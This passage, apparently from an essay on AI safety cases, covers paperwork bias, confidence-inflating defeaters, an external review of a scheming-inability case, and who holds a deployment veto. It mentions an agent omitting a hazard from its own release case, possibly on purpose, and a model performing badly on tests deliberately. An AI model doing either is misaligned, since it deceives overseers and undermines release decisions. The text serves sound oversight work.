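A component case might not be reassuring. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can keep arguing that their most capable models can't scheme, especially after the attack on Hugging Face. They know of no published case arguing that a model is safe everywhere because its goals are sound. A developer that can't make either argument could still help its customers by publishing the model's known failures.

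### Paperwork, bias and AI-written cases

A company can complete a safety case without anyone understanding the risk. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) warns that organisations may come to value producing documents over making sound judgements. People also tend to think they understand a complex system until someone asks them to explain it step by step. These are strong reasons not to judge a case by its length or polish. The tests written for RobotCorp are a sensible but untested response. A shop could try a simple version by asking its finance director to explain the case without notes.

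AI makes the problem worse, because a model can write a fluent case faster than anyone can think it through. Bloomfield compares this to AI-assisted programming, where people can end up with working code that they don't understand well enough to correct. An agent might also help write the case for its own release and leave out a hazard, by mistake or on purpose. RobotCorp's rules allowed its agent to help with drafting, but gave no weight to anything it wrote unless somebody confirmed it independently. A checking tool that the agent had helped build didn't count as an independent check.

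The people who write a safety case usually want the product released, and they can make the case look well tested by listing weak objections and refuting them. *Defeater Cards* (2026) calls these objections "confidence-inflating" defeaters and warns against them, as well as against confidence figures that create an illusion of rigour. It recommends recording why the team raised or dismissed each defeater, so that a reviewer can check the reasoning. But a record can't reveal a defeater that nobody on the team wanted to find, which is the best reason to involve outsiders.

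In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) show what outsiders can contribute. Their team of six set out to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro wasn't safe to deploy. They found that the safety case didn't define severe harm or specify whether it covered the model's tools as well as the model. They also found counterexamples to the idea that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million after 45 minutes of trading. Neither accident involved stealth or scheming, but both show that ordinary controls can let a disastrous change through.

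The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind, so some of the documents they found missing may exist. Their review took about four person-months over three months, which is as long as RobotCorp's claim was meant to last. A company that updates its agent every few weeks couldn't repeat such a review for each update. The reviewers suggest that closer contact would partly solve this, because they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before doing more work. A company could also keep the parts of its case that don't depend on the model, such as the proof about payment limits, and have outsiders review only what has changed.

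### Claims that nobody can support, and the power to refuse

Some claims may be impossible to support with the available evidence. The reviewers judged that Google DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that the model performed poorly on those tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked dangerous stealth in real use. The model might have done badly on purpose, or might do better with other tools. The reviewers concluded that behavioural tests alone can't justify a decision with very high stakes.

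A safety case can help a company find a claim that it can support, though it can't create missing evidence. If the shop's payment code limits what theft could achieve, the shop doesn't need to show that its model would never try to steal. RobotCorp can try the same approach with physical limits on its robots. A company that can't support any useful claim shouldn't deploy the agent, and a good safety case will make the reason clear.

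A safety case only works if somebody can refuse deployment. The reviewers couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used its case to decide on deployment or had published it purely as research. At RobotCorp, where the aim was to speed up product development, the head of product development made the decision. That person would probably understand the benefits well, but would also have the most to gain from approval. A company should give a veto to someone whose budget and bonus don't depend on the release, and should let that person ask for more evidence without having to prove that the agent is dangerous.

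For the refund agent, that could be the finance director, as long as someone else is responsible for the savings. The director also needs a workable alternative to approving the agent. If the shop has already dismissed the staff who processed refunds, rejecting the agent would leave customers without their money, so the director would be under great pressure to approve it whatever the safety case contained.
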